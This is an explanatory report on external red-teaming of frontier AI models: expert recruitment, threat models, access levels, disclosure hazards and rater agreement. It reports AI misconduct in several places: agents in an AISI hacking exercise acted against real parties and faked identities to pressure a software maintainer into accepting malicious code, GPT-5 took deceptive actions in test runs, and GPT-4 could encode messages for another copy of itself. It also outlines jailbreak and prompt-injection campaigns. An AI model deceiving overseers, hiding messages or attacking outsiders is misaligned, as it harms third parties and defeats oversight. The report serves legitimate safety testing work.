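# External red-teaming of frontier AI models: working with domain experts, securing test access and disclosing flaws

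## What external red-teaming is and why developers use it

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or its safeguards by people who do not work for the company that built it. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for ways past the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to keep those abilities from people who would misuse them. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has invited outsiders to attack its most advanced ("frontier") models since 2022. It describes much of this work in system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its testing and risks.

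### Red-teaming and its neighbours

People often use "red-teaming" loosely to include outside examinations of a model that involve no attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes between these kinds of testing more strictly than most.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects of these evaluations included offensive hacking, planning laboratory work and whether the model would deceive its overseers.

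In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outsiders check its methods and evidence. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The concern was that a malicious actor might retrain it to be dangerous, and few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to test this by retraining the model themselves. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and explained why it rejected the others.

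In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their own field on the model and score the help they get. A panel did this with biological scenarios for GPT-5, using a helpful-only model, which is a version trained to answer every request. The aim was to judge uplift, meaning how much the model would improve a person's ability to do the task compared with other available help.

Red-teaming, in this scheme, means attacking specific safeguards in detail and collecting data for later tests. Its results mean something different from those of an evaluation with the safeguards off, which measures what the model can do but not whether a customer could get it to do those things. A red team that fails to break a filter has learned something about the filter but very little about what the model could do without it.

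Other bodies use the term "red-teaming" more loosely. The 2023 US executive order on AI applied it to any "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024). Those weaknesses include discriminatory answers and unforeseen behaviour as well as broken safeguards. A year before OpenAI made its finer distinctions, its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) used the term just as broadly, for any structured exploration of a new system's risks by people or by AI. That definition would include expert probing.

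The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts outside work by its function instead. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, check the conclusions by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum puts adversarial testing in the second category. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a wider judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, which may also draw on documents and interviews. This vocabulary isn't settled, so a reader who sees "external red-teaming" in a system card should check what the testers did and which version of the model they tested.

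### Who takes part and what they want

Developers want evidence to help them decide whether a model is fit for release, and they want other people to believe that evidence. OpenAI says it invites outsiders in partly to protect against "self-confirmation". Developers also want some control over what the outsiders publish. OpenAI's stated principles would give laboratories time to fix a problem before publication and let them ask for redactions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

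Invited testers are often third-party assessors, outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's safety evidence, usually under contract. Examples include METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models scheme against their overseers. Assessors want enough access to reach their own conclusions, and they want to publish them because findings that only the developer sees do little to build anyone else's trust.

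Government institutes test models as part of their duty to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its role as identifying risks before they reach the public. Developers give it access to versions that customers can't buy, including models with their misuse filters switched off.

Uninvited researchers have no contract with the developer and usually have only the access any customer has. They typically want to investigate a released product and publish the results without losing their accounts or being sued. Some enter public contests that offer prizes for finding flaws.

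Users want a product that works and does not hurt them. They have no say in the testing, but they are exposed to any flaws it misses. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many different adversaries start to probe the system.

### Four purposes

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons why OpenAI brings in outside red-teamers. One is to discover risks that nobody has listed yet. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built protections against this and a test that detects any departure from the preset voices.

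External red-teamers also stress-test existing protections. Those testing DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

Other campaigns need knowledge that an AI company may not have in-house, such as knowledge of regional politics, law or medicine. Scientists examined how well models in the o1 family could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled questions of laboratory safety.

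The remaining purpose is independent judgement, which should reduce both real and perceived conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues attach no case to this one, but o1 supplies an example here too. OpenAI told the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that Apollo Research had tested o1 for scheming and METR had tested its ability to work autonomously, and that the system card reported on both. (By OpenAI's later definitions, these were independent evaluations and not red-teaming.)

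The evidence for these four reasons is uneven. The voice imitation and the DALL-E requests are specific flaws with specific repairs. For o1, Ahmad and colleagues report that scientists took part, but not what OpenAI changed as a result. Independence is even harder to show by example because it depends on who chooses the testers and who approves what they publish. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications.

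Human testers are most useful where a model can do something new and no reliable benchmark exists, and developers can also turn the testers' work into a benchmark. After open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images and self-harm, OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many more like them. The company could then run the enlarged set cheaply against later versions. Reusing the prompts in this way partly offsets two weaknesses that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. Red-teaming campaigns are expensive, and each one tests a model at a single moment, though developers keep changing their models after release.

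### From image generators to agents

OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex, an early programming model, but it says its external red-teaming began with DALL-E 2 in early 2022. For GPT-4, a year later, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that a model might act autonomously or seek power. It also let outside laboratories evaluate early versions before release.

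In those years, an evaluator usually sent a prompt, the model answered, and somebody judged the answer. Current frontier models work as agents that use tools, keep track of a task over many steps and act on other systems. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to describe both the model and its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a test task. The same model may finish a long task in one harness but fail to complete it in another.

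The shift from chatbots to agents made testing riskier for uninvolved people. A tester can keep a chatbot's bad text private, but an agent that fails a test may already have affected a stranger's computer.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it cautions that its own design choices contributed to the behaviour.

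AISI had left the internet connected and the developers' misuse filters off because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could get out of the models. A realistic test of an agent's dangerous abilities requires much the same conditions that let the agent do the most damage.

Accidents can produce the same exposure. OpenAI (2026) described a test by the security firm Irregular. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Scientific American reported that earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had also gone online by accident.

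### Access, publication and information hazards

Good testing needs access and the freedom to publish, and both can cause harm.

Assessors have pressed for more access throughout 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that year, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest here, as one of the organisations that would receive the access. But the research institute GovAI reached a similar view in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It found that outsiders have mostly worked through external interfaces, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally.

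In November 2026 OpenAI admitted its first embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access to non-public systems or staff. They came from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Critics thought the terms were much too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

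The argument for limiting testers' access is that any access they are given could be stolen. Someone who stole a tester's login to a helpful-only model, for example, could use a system trained to refuse nothing. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because embedded assessors work on the developer's premises and under its security controls. Their supporters still disagree about how much assessors need, and at present the developer decides.

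Publishing red-teaming findings raises the problem of information hazards, which are true findings whose spread could help someone cause harm. The standard example in this field is a new jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Once a description circulates, people who could never have found the technique can use it. Precise reports increase the hazard, because the detail an engineer needs to reproduce a flaw will often help an attacker equally well. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red-teaming itself creates such information, which sits in transcripts and notes even before publication, and they call for strict control over who can see it.

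Hazards also differ in how long they last. A developer can often fix a jailbreak, which makes a description of it much less useful to an attacker. But if testers get a model to produce sound instructions for making a weapon, those instructions remain sound even after the model is fixed. So disclosure of a jailbreak may only need to be delayed, while the details of the weapon instructions may have to stay private permanently.

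Keeping a flaw secret also has drawbacks. Other developers may be selling models with the same flaw, and users continue to trust a protection that does not work. A developer may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage is dangerous or merely embarrassing. Some assessors have negotiated a partial remedy. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce may state publicly that the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency"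 and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's own agreement.

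## Planning a test campaign with domain experts

A red-teaming campaign tests one model, or one kind of risk, with a chosen group of people and limited time. Ahmad and colleagues describe the order in which OpenAI plans one. Staff first identify what they don't know about the model and who might use it to cause harm. They then choose the testers, decide which version of the model the testers will use, and write the instructions. The order matters because each decision narrows the next. For example, a company that hires twenty virologists before deciding which risks to test will learn mostly about virology, even if the main danger is elsewhere.

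### From open questions to priorities

The open questions usually come from what is new. For example, early results may suggest that a model has become much better at chemistry, or the product may be about to gain a web browser. Ahmad and colleagues also consider where earlier models broke OpenAI's content rules and how people will probably use the new one. OpenAI's staff normally draft the first list of questions because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then refine it or add to it.

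The next step is the threat model, an account of who could harm whom, and how. Ahmad and colleagues reduce it to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The words "or what" matter because a model can cause harm without anyone intending it. For medicine, they ask whether a model has become overconfident or invents citations, mistakes that could harm a patient. In cybersecurity, the harm comes from a criminal who uses the model to attack somebody else. A medical campaign therefore needs doctors who will use the model as they would at work, while a cybersecurity campaign needs people who can think like the criminal.

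OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains an unusually full account of how experts help to build a threat model. ChatGPT Agent browses the web and runs code to complete tasks for its user, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. With specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, the company worked through six questions:

- What harms could follow from a model with strong biological abilities?
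- In what scenarios could those harms arise?
- What routes to a weapon would each scenario involve?
- Which steps on each route must an attacker get past, and how would AI help?
- Which weaknesses in the product would the attacker exploit to complete those steps?
- What countermeasures would close those weaknesses?

The group kept the scenarios that were most plausible, gave AI a central part, led to serious harm and could teach broader lessons. It then looked for "critical" steps. A step was critical if failure there would stop or badly slow an attacker, several types of attacker would have to take it, and AI would be of real help with it. Identifying these steps turns a general fear of bioweapons into something a tester can work on. OpenAI later gave its red-teamers scoring sheets that matched the steps.

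The experts also led OpenAI to consider a risk that its formal threshold didn't cover. The threshold concerned novices who get help with known biological threats, but the experts pointed out that a model could also help people who are already skilled. OpenAI added protections against that risk too before release. If it had brought in the experts only to attack a finished product, it might have learned about the gap too late to do much about it.

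Testing priorities depend on the threat model, the product and what benchmarks can't yet measure. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI cared most about misleading pictures and biased depictions of people, so it needed quite different testers from the scientists and security specialists who examined GPT-4.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, the testing priorities were violent attack planning, bioweapons, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that over 400 outside testers and experts put in more than 5,000 hours, or about twelve hours each. The company designed each campaign to test a specific hypothesis about the model's safety. This is good practice because testers can find a claim such as "experts will find this model safer than the last one" to be false, but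 they can't tell when they have finished a task as open-ended as "explore biological risk".

### Finding and vetting the experts

One of the GPT-5 campaigns shows why the mix of testers matters. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through its API, the interface that lets outside programmers build on a model. About half had substantial experience of red-teaming OpenAI's models. The rest had backgrounds in computational biology and knew the specialised design software that a model might help someone to use. The testers shared a chat channel to build on each other's discoveries. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three reports contained information specific enough to help someone make a weapon, and found that its monitoring system would have blocked all three. Even a skilled prompt writer would need knowledge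 of biology to tell those three reports from the other 43.

In 2023 OpenAI put out an open call for experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool meant to replace the one-off searches it had made before each big release. The call listed more than two dozen fields, from chemistry and child safety to linguistics and finance. OpenAI asked for demonstrated expertise and no conflicts of interest, but did not require experience with AI. It favoured geographic spread and people fluent in more than one language. Members would be paid, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and might work as little as five hours a year.

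OpenAI said it would favour new perspectives in successive campaigns, but all 16 network members who tested ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards had taken part in its earlier biosafety red teams. All of them also had relevant doctorates. Veterans waste less time and know which defences the company has already strengthened, but they may keep returning to the kinds of attack that worked before. A planner with enough money can hire both veterans and newcomers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5 biologists.

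Specialist organisations offer a ready-made team, often with its own tests. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences. Another firm, Gryphon Scientific, had helped write OpenAI's test questions and marking schemes. There are few such organisations, and the same ones often work on several stages. SecureBio staff helped review OpenAI's threat model, and SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions for OpenAI's own testing and then assessed the product externally. Anything SecureBio overlooked could therefore be missed at all three stages. A developer can reduce this risk by asking someone else to review the threat model.

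Microsoft is trying to enlarge the pool of experts through the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which it announced in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One half of the programme gives modest sums to 18 university laboratories on six continents. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every laboratory received that much, the total would be $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't owe Microsoft any testing in return.

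Microsoft recruits outside experts through the other half of EXTRA, a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming directly when its own staff lack the knowledge. Microsoft wants researchers, practitioners and regional experts who understand particular languages, cultures, technical fields or types of attack. In the announcement, it does not explain how it will vet these experts or what it will pay them.

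Testers with different languages and backgrounds find different flaws. A tester who speaks only English cannot discover that a model grants requests in Tamil that it refuses in English. A former police officer and a former intelligence analyst will notice different things in the same attack plan. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at IIT Madras, argues in Microsoft's announcement that advances in AI create new risks particularly in low-resource settings, where local conditions need more study. Breadth can also have unplanned benefits. Ahmad and colleagues report that the varied voices and accents in the red-teaming data for GPT-4o's speech feature helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

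Neither company has published a comparison of what broad and narrow panels find, so the size of the benefit is unknown. On a fixed budget, every added language or profession also leaves fewer people in each area. A panel with only one Tamil-speaking virologist, for example, has nobody to check that person's judgement.

### Writing the instructions

Testers need to know what the model can do, what safeguards it has, how to use the interface, which risks to focus on and how to write up what they find. The amount of further instruction should depend on how well the developer understands the problem.

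Open-ended instructions, which leave testers free to explore the model, suit a new ability or a new kind of product, when nobody can yet list what might go wrong. Red-teamers working this way discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as strings of ordinary characters. OpenAI had not been measuring this ability. It then tested whether one copy of the model could encrypt or compress a message that another copy could read.

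Structured instructions suit decisions that depend on a comparison or a count, such as whether a safeguard is good enough or a new model is safer than the old one, because every tester attempts the same tasks and reports them in the same form. In another of the GPT-5 biology campaigns, testers tried to score as high as they could on ten fixed scoring sheets. Each tester used either GPT-5 or an older model, o3, so that OpenAI could compare the scores. The scores were fairly similar, with o3 often revealing slightly more.

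Testers given a fixed scoring sheet stop looking for anything that isn't on it. In the ChatGPT Agent campaign, OpenAI allowed for unexpected findings by letting the 16 testers also send in conversations that they thought were safe but worth a second look. They sent 69 of these, including 25 in which the model had refused harmless questions, along with 110 submissions that they considered unsafe.

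The two styles can also be combined, so that the same conversations provide both free exploration and a measurement. To test models on violent attack planning, OpenAI recruited 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement and let them try whatever approaches their experience suggested. The interface sent each message to both GPT-5 and o3 and showed the two answers side by side without naming the models. The testers, who judged which answer was safer, chose GPT-5's in 65% of comparisons, partly because its answers contained less detail. This result compares the two models but doesn't establish whether either was safe enough.

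### What the developer owes its testers

Red-teamers spend hours thinking like an attacker and reading the model's responses. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can make them less productive and harm them psychologically, and are most concerned about members of marginalised groups. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support.

Consent means little unless it is specific. Someone who has agreed to "test a chatbot" has not agreed to read sexual material about children or detailed threats against their own ethnic group. Testers should know beforehand what kinds of content they may see, who will read their transcripts and what could happen to their accounts. During the ChatGPT Agent campaign, for example, OpenAI put two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement system to see whether staff would catch the testers. Staff caught them and banned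 their accounts. The test was sensible, but the bans could have been an unpleasant surprise to a tester who hadn't been warned.

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and says that payment never depends on the results. This protects both the testers and their findings. A bonus for each jailbreak would encourage testers to exaggerate trivial ones, and paying only for favorable results would tend to bias testers toward reporting them.

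Ahmad and colleagues don't suggest limits on exposure, so planners have to set their own. Reasonable limits would include short sessions on the worst material, rotation between topics, and a right to refuse a topic without losing pay or future work. Support should continue after the campaign ends, because confidentiality may prevent testers from talking to friends or colleagues about what they saw.

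Early access also gives testers an advantage over their competitors. A scientist who sees a model months before release can plan experiments around it, and a founder can plan a product. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners" and say that it needs addressing, but they propose no solution. Excluding everyone with a stake, as the Red Teaming Network's rule against conflicts of interest might seem to require, would rule out many of the people who know a field best. It would be more workable to make testers declare their interests, bar them from using what they learn until release, and avoid inviting the same few groups every time.

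### Expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

Expert probing relies more on an expert's judgement than attacking a filter does. OpenAI used it in biology for both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, each time with a helpful-only model. The experts took the model through scenarios they had devised, from beginning to end, and scored how much it would help an expert like them and how much it would help a novice.

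The two scores can easily differ. A model that repeats textbook knowledge helps an expert little but may help a beginner a lot. Advice on a subtle laboratory problem could save an expert a week but be useless to someone who cannot carry out the procedure.

For ChatGPT Agent, the panel had seven members with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity, according to the system card. Each spent three to five hours with the model, then filled in a survey. On average they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It did best on knowledge questions, where its answers approached specialist level, but worse at operating software and carrying out tasks online, possibly because of technical faults.

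The 7.7 score measures task completion, and OpenAI reports the panel's views on uplift only in words. The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience and the model could compress days of reading into minutes. Someone with only undergraduate biology would still lack practical skill and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The panel's concern was a resourceful novice who persisted despite these obstacles.

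This is useful evidence about where the danger lies, but weak evidence of its size. Seven people spent at most 35 hours in total on the work. OpenAI reports an average without the spread of individual scores, and it does not report how the same tasks would have gone with a search engine. A model can score well on a task and still provide no uplift if the answer is easy to find elsewhere.

Other experts examined the same product for different purposes. Signature Science's specialists wrote scenarios about designing new biological threats, using a version without the usual safeguards. They found that the model summarised published work well but did not significantly help to design new threats that were both feasible and dangerous. Eight people from SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version, and two of its virologists spent about ten hours on manual red-teaming. SecureBio was more concerned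 because it thought the agent's skill at finding and combining obscure sources gave it some new abilities that a malicious user would value. OpenAI decided to apply its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Less is public about GPT-5. OpenAI says the GPT-5 system card also covers the expert probing, but the card gives no panel size or uplift scores for it. The card does describe another side-by-side comparison, in which people who held or were studying for doctorates judged GPT-5 safer than o3 on bioweapons questions 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points. It also reports SecureBio's view that the helpful-only versions of the two models had broadly similar abilities. Neither result measures uplift to a novice or an expert, so an outside reader cannot check what the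 GPT-5 panel concluded.

When experts score novice uplift, they are predicting how much a model would help someone else. OpenAI tested uplift more directly for ChatGPT Agent. It gave contractors with scientific or technical training, but none in biology, two one-hour quizzes, one on producing a toxin and the other on producing a dangerous bacterium. They took one quiz with search engines alone and the other with both search engines and the agent. The average score on the toxin quiz was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the bacterium quiz, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. The contractors also used the product with its safeguards on, so the results provide little evidence about what the underlying model could have taught them.

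Later trials suggest that how much models help novices depends largely on whether the task involves a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biological tasks done at a computer, novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. In a trial of real laboratory work with models from mid-2025, 5% of novices with a model completed all three core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* stresses the wide margins of error and signs of benefit on individual tasks. Both findings fit what the seven experts said about knowledge and practical skill. They also give planners a reason to follow expert probing with a trial on novices when a release decision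 depends on how much the model helps them.

### When the relevant knowledge is secret

A company cannot grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons if its staff are not allowed to see the correct answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore divided the work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

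The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. This let government experts ask questions and judge answers that Anthropic's employees were not authorized to see. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that after a year of testing, the NNSA had produced a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development.

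Anthropic wanted to turn the list into a classifier, a program that would sort harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones, but it did not want to give its users' conversations to the government. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA instead supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases from them. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged the cases correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts and that the classifier was 96% accurate.

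The arrangement let each side contribute what it knew without revealing it, but few people can check the whole. Anthropic cannot know whether the list of warning signs leaves out something important, and outsiders can examine neither the list nor the conversations. Axios also reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the 96% figure would overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* adds that early data from real conversations looked good, and that the company would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

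Testing for chemical weapons risks also requires scarce expertise. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, Anthropic hired two individual experts with long experience of chemical weapons synthesis from the defensive side. With a panel that small, one person's misjudgement can change the conclusion.

### When experts disagree

The simplest safeguard is to have two experts judge the same transcripts separately and measure how often they agree. Suppose that each of them reads 100 transcripts and flags those that contain dangerous help:

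| | Expert B flags | Expert B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A flags** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Expert A clears** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 80 of the 100 transcripts, so raw agreement is 80%. This overstates how much their judgments align, because two people who flagged transcripts at random would often agree too. Each expert flags 30% and clears 70%. By chance, both would flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the transcripts and both would clear 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total agreement of 58%.

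Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these experts are about halfway between the two. With only 100 transcripts, the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71.

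Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if dangerous answers are rare, as they often are in this field. Suppose that both experts flag the same 5 transcripts, both clear 75, and they disagree on the other 20. Raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa falls to about 0.22. A report should therefore give the whole table. In the original example, the table shows that 40 transcripts were flagged by at least one expert and that only half of those were flagged by both.

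The 20 disputed transcripts are often the most informative. Dropping them would leave only the easy cases and make the experts look more reliable than they are. Letting the more senior expert decide would hide the disagreement. It is better for each expert to write down their reasons before they discuss the transcripts, and for someone to sort the disputes by cause.

Some disagreements will be about facts. One expert may have spotted an error that makes the model's instructions useless, or may know a technique that the other has never used. The planner can settle some of these disagreements from the published literature, and more by asking a third expert with the right speciality who doesn't know how the others voted. Other disagreements will come from the grading instructions. If "dangerous help" meant "more than a textbook gives" to one expert and "enough to act on" to the other, the planner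 should rewrite the definition and have both of them judge all 100 transcripts again, since they may have agreed on some transcripts for different reasons.

The remaining disagreements will be about how much risk is acceptable, which more biological knowledge won't resolve. The developer has to decide, and should record who decided and why. Until then, the prudent course is to treat the disputed transcripts as dangerous and report that between 20% and 40% of transcripts contained dangerous help, depending on whose judgement one accepts. The original kappa should stay in the report even if the experts later agree, because it shows how far to trust a single expert on the next batch.

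Published reports rarely allow this kind of check. For ChatGPT Agent, biology experts labelled the examples that OpenAI used to test its monitoring system. OpenAI says the labels were "cross calibrated" but gives no figure for agreement. It acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and that its policy may sometimes conflict with their assessments.

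### When the model outperforms the expert

Agreement between experts is reassuring only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that this would get harder as models improved, and it has. In SecureBio's tests, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 41% on a set of virology problems, while human experts averaged 23% on questions matched to their own specialities. By 2026, SecureBio had found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all the human experts on that test. An expert reading such a model's answer may mistake a correct but unfamiliar step for an error, or miss an error that is stated confidently.

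For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its experts to compare the model's help with what they would get from sources and from other experts of varying quality. Comparing is easier than grading because people can often recognise advice that is better than their own. Anthropic also had people with doctorates in biology use the model to construct the same catastrophic scenarios, and assessed whether the results were feasible. Every plan the participants produced had critical flaws, as did every plan the model produced alone, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. The experts also identified specific weaknesses, such as needless complexity and a poor sense of which plans would work.

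This suggests that even when a model knows more facts than its judges, they can still assess its practical judgement. But the assessment then depends heavily on a few people. Anthropic concedes that the model had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests and that the company's conclusions increasingly depend on subjective judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the assessment of a later model on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk depended on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no third party had verified the result.

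More experts would help, provided they worked separately and the developer published how far they agreed. Dividing a long answer among specialists also helps, because a virologist and a process engineer can each judge the part they know. The most dependable check is to examine a practical result instead of reading an answer. In the laboratory trial of novices, scientists who did not know which group a participant belonged to compared what that person had made with criteria fixed in advance. Such trials are slow and expensive, and for the most dangerous work they have to use harmless substitutes, so much of the assessment will still depend on expert opinion.

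## Choosing the model version, access level and interface

An expert's findings apply only to the model version they tested. When SecureBio gave GPT-5 a series of long biological tasks, the version with safeguards refused every prompt. On one of those tasks, a helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1, according to OpenAI's system card. A report on either version alone would have been misleading. Planners therefore need to define their question before they choose the version, the interface and how much of the model's inner workings testers may see.

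### Four stages of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four stages at which a developer can give testers access, based on which "mitigations", or safeguards, are in place. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as trained refusals. Others are part of the system around it, such as filters that stop an answer before the user sees it.

At the earliest stage, the model has no mitigations, and testers can spot emerging abilities while the developer still has time to change the training. But the model is often hard to use because it hasn't yet been trained to be helpful, so testers may underrate its abilities. Their findings may also be obsolete by the time the model is finished.

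A helpful-only model avoids the first problem, because the developer makes it from a model that is already capable. It is the usual choice for measuring dangerous abilities, but it can score lower than the standard version. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored about 43% and the standard version 54%. For the older o3, the scores were 46% and 58%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The extra training may have reduced the models' accuracy, and the two GPT-5 versions also dated from different weeks. A careful assessor would run both versions and take the higher score as the better guide to ability.

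Helpful-only models are a worse guide to how the released model will behave. Apollo Research found that the standard GPT-5 took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of its test runs, compared with 28% for the helpful-only version. Testers who want to measure how often the released model deceives people need access to the version that the developer will release.

With partial mitigations, the model typically has its trained refusals but not the outer filters, so testers can measure how many unsafe answers the filters will need to block. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with difficult prompts that biologists had written in an earlier red-teaming campaign. With training alone, the model answered safely about 92% of the time, leaving about 8% to the remaining safeguards.

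Testing a model with all its mitigations before release shows whether they work together, while the developer can still fix them. In a contest on a platform run by the security firm Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get forbidden biological information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and examined ten examples of each. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of these 60 jailbreaks, which had all worked against the model itself.

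Even a test setup with every filter in place may lack the staff and procedures that catch offenders on a live service. AISI found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's defences. OpenAI said it was patching the flaw and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That may be true, but testers can't tell whether the ban would come soon enough if they test only the model and its filters.

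Testing after release is the only kind that covers everything, including account enforcement and the product's connections to other services. But users are then exposed to any flaw before the testers find it.

### Comparing the interfaces

The public product most closely matches what people experience, and some flaws exist only there. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email and which a test of the model alone could not have covered. The groups reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable, and the company changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before launch.

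But a tester using the product might not know which model produced a bad answer. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and it switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit.

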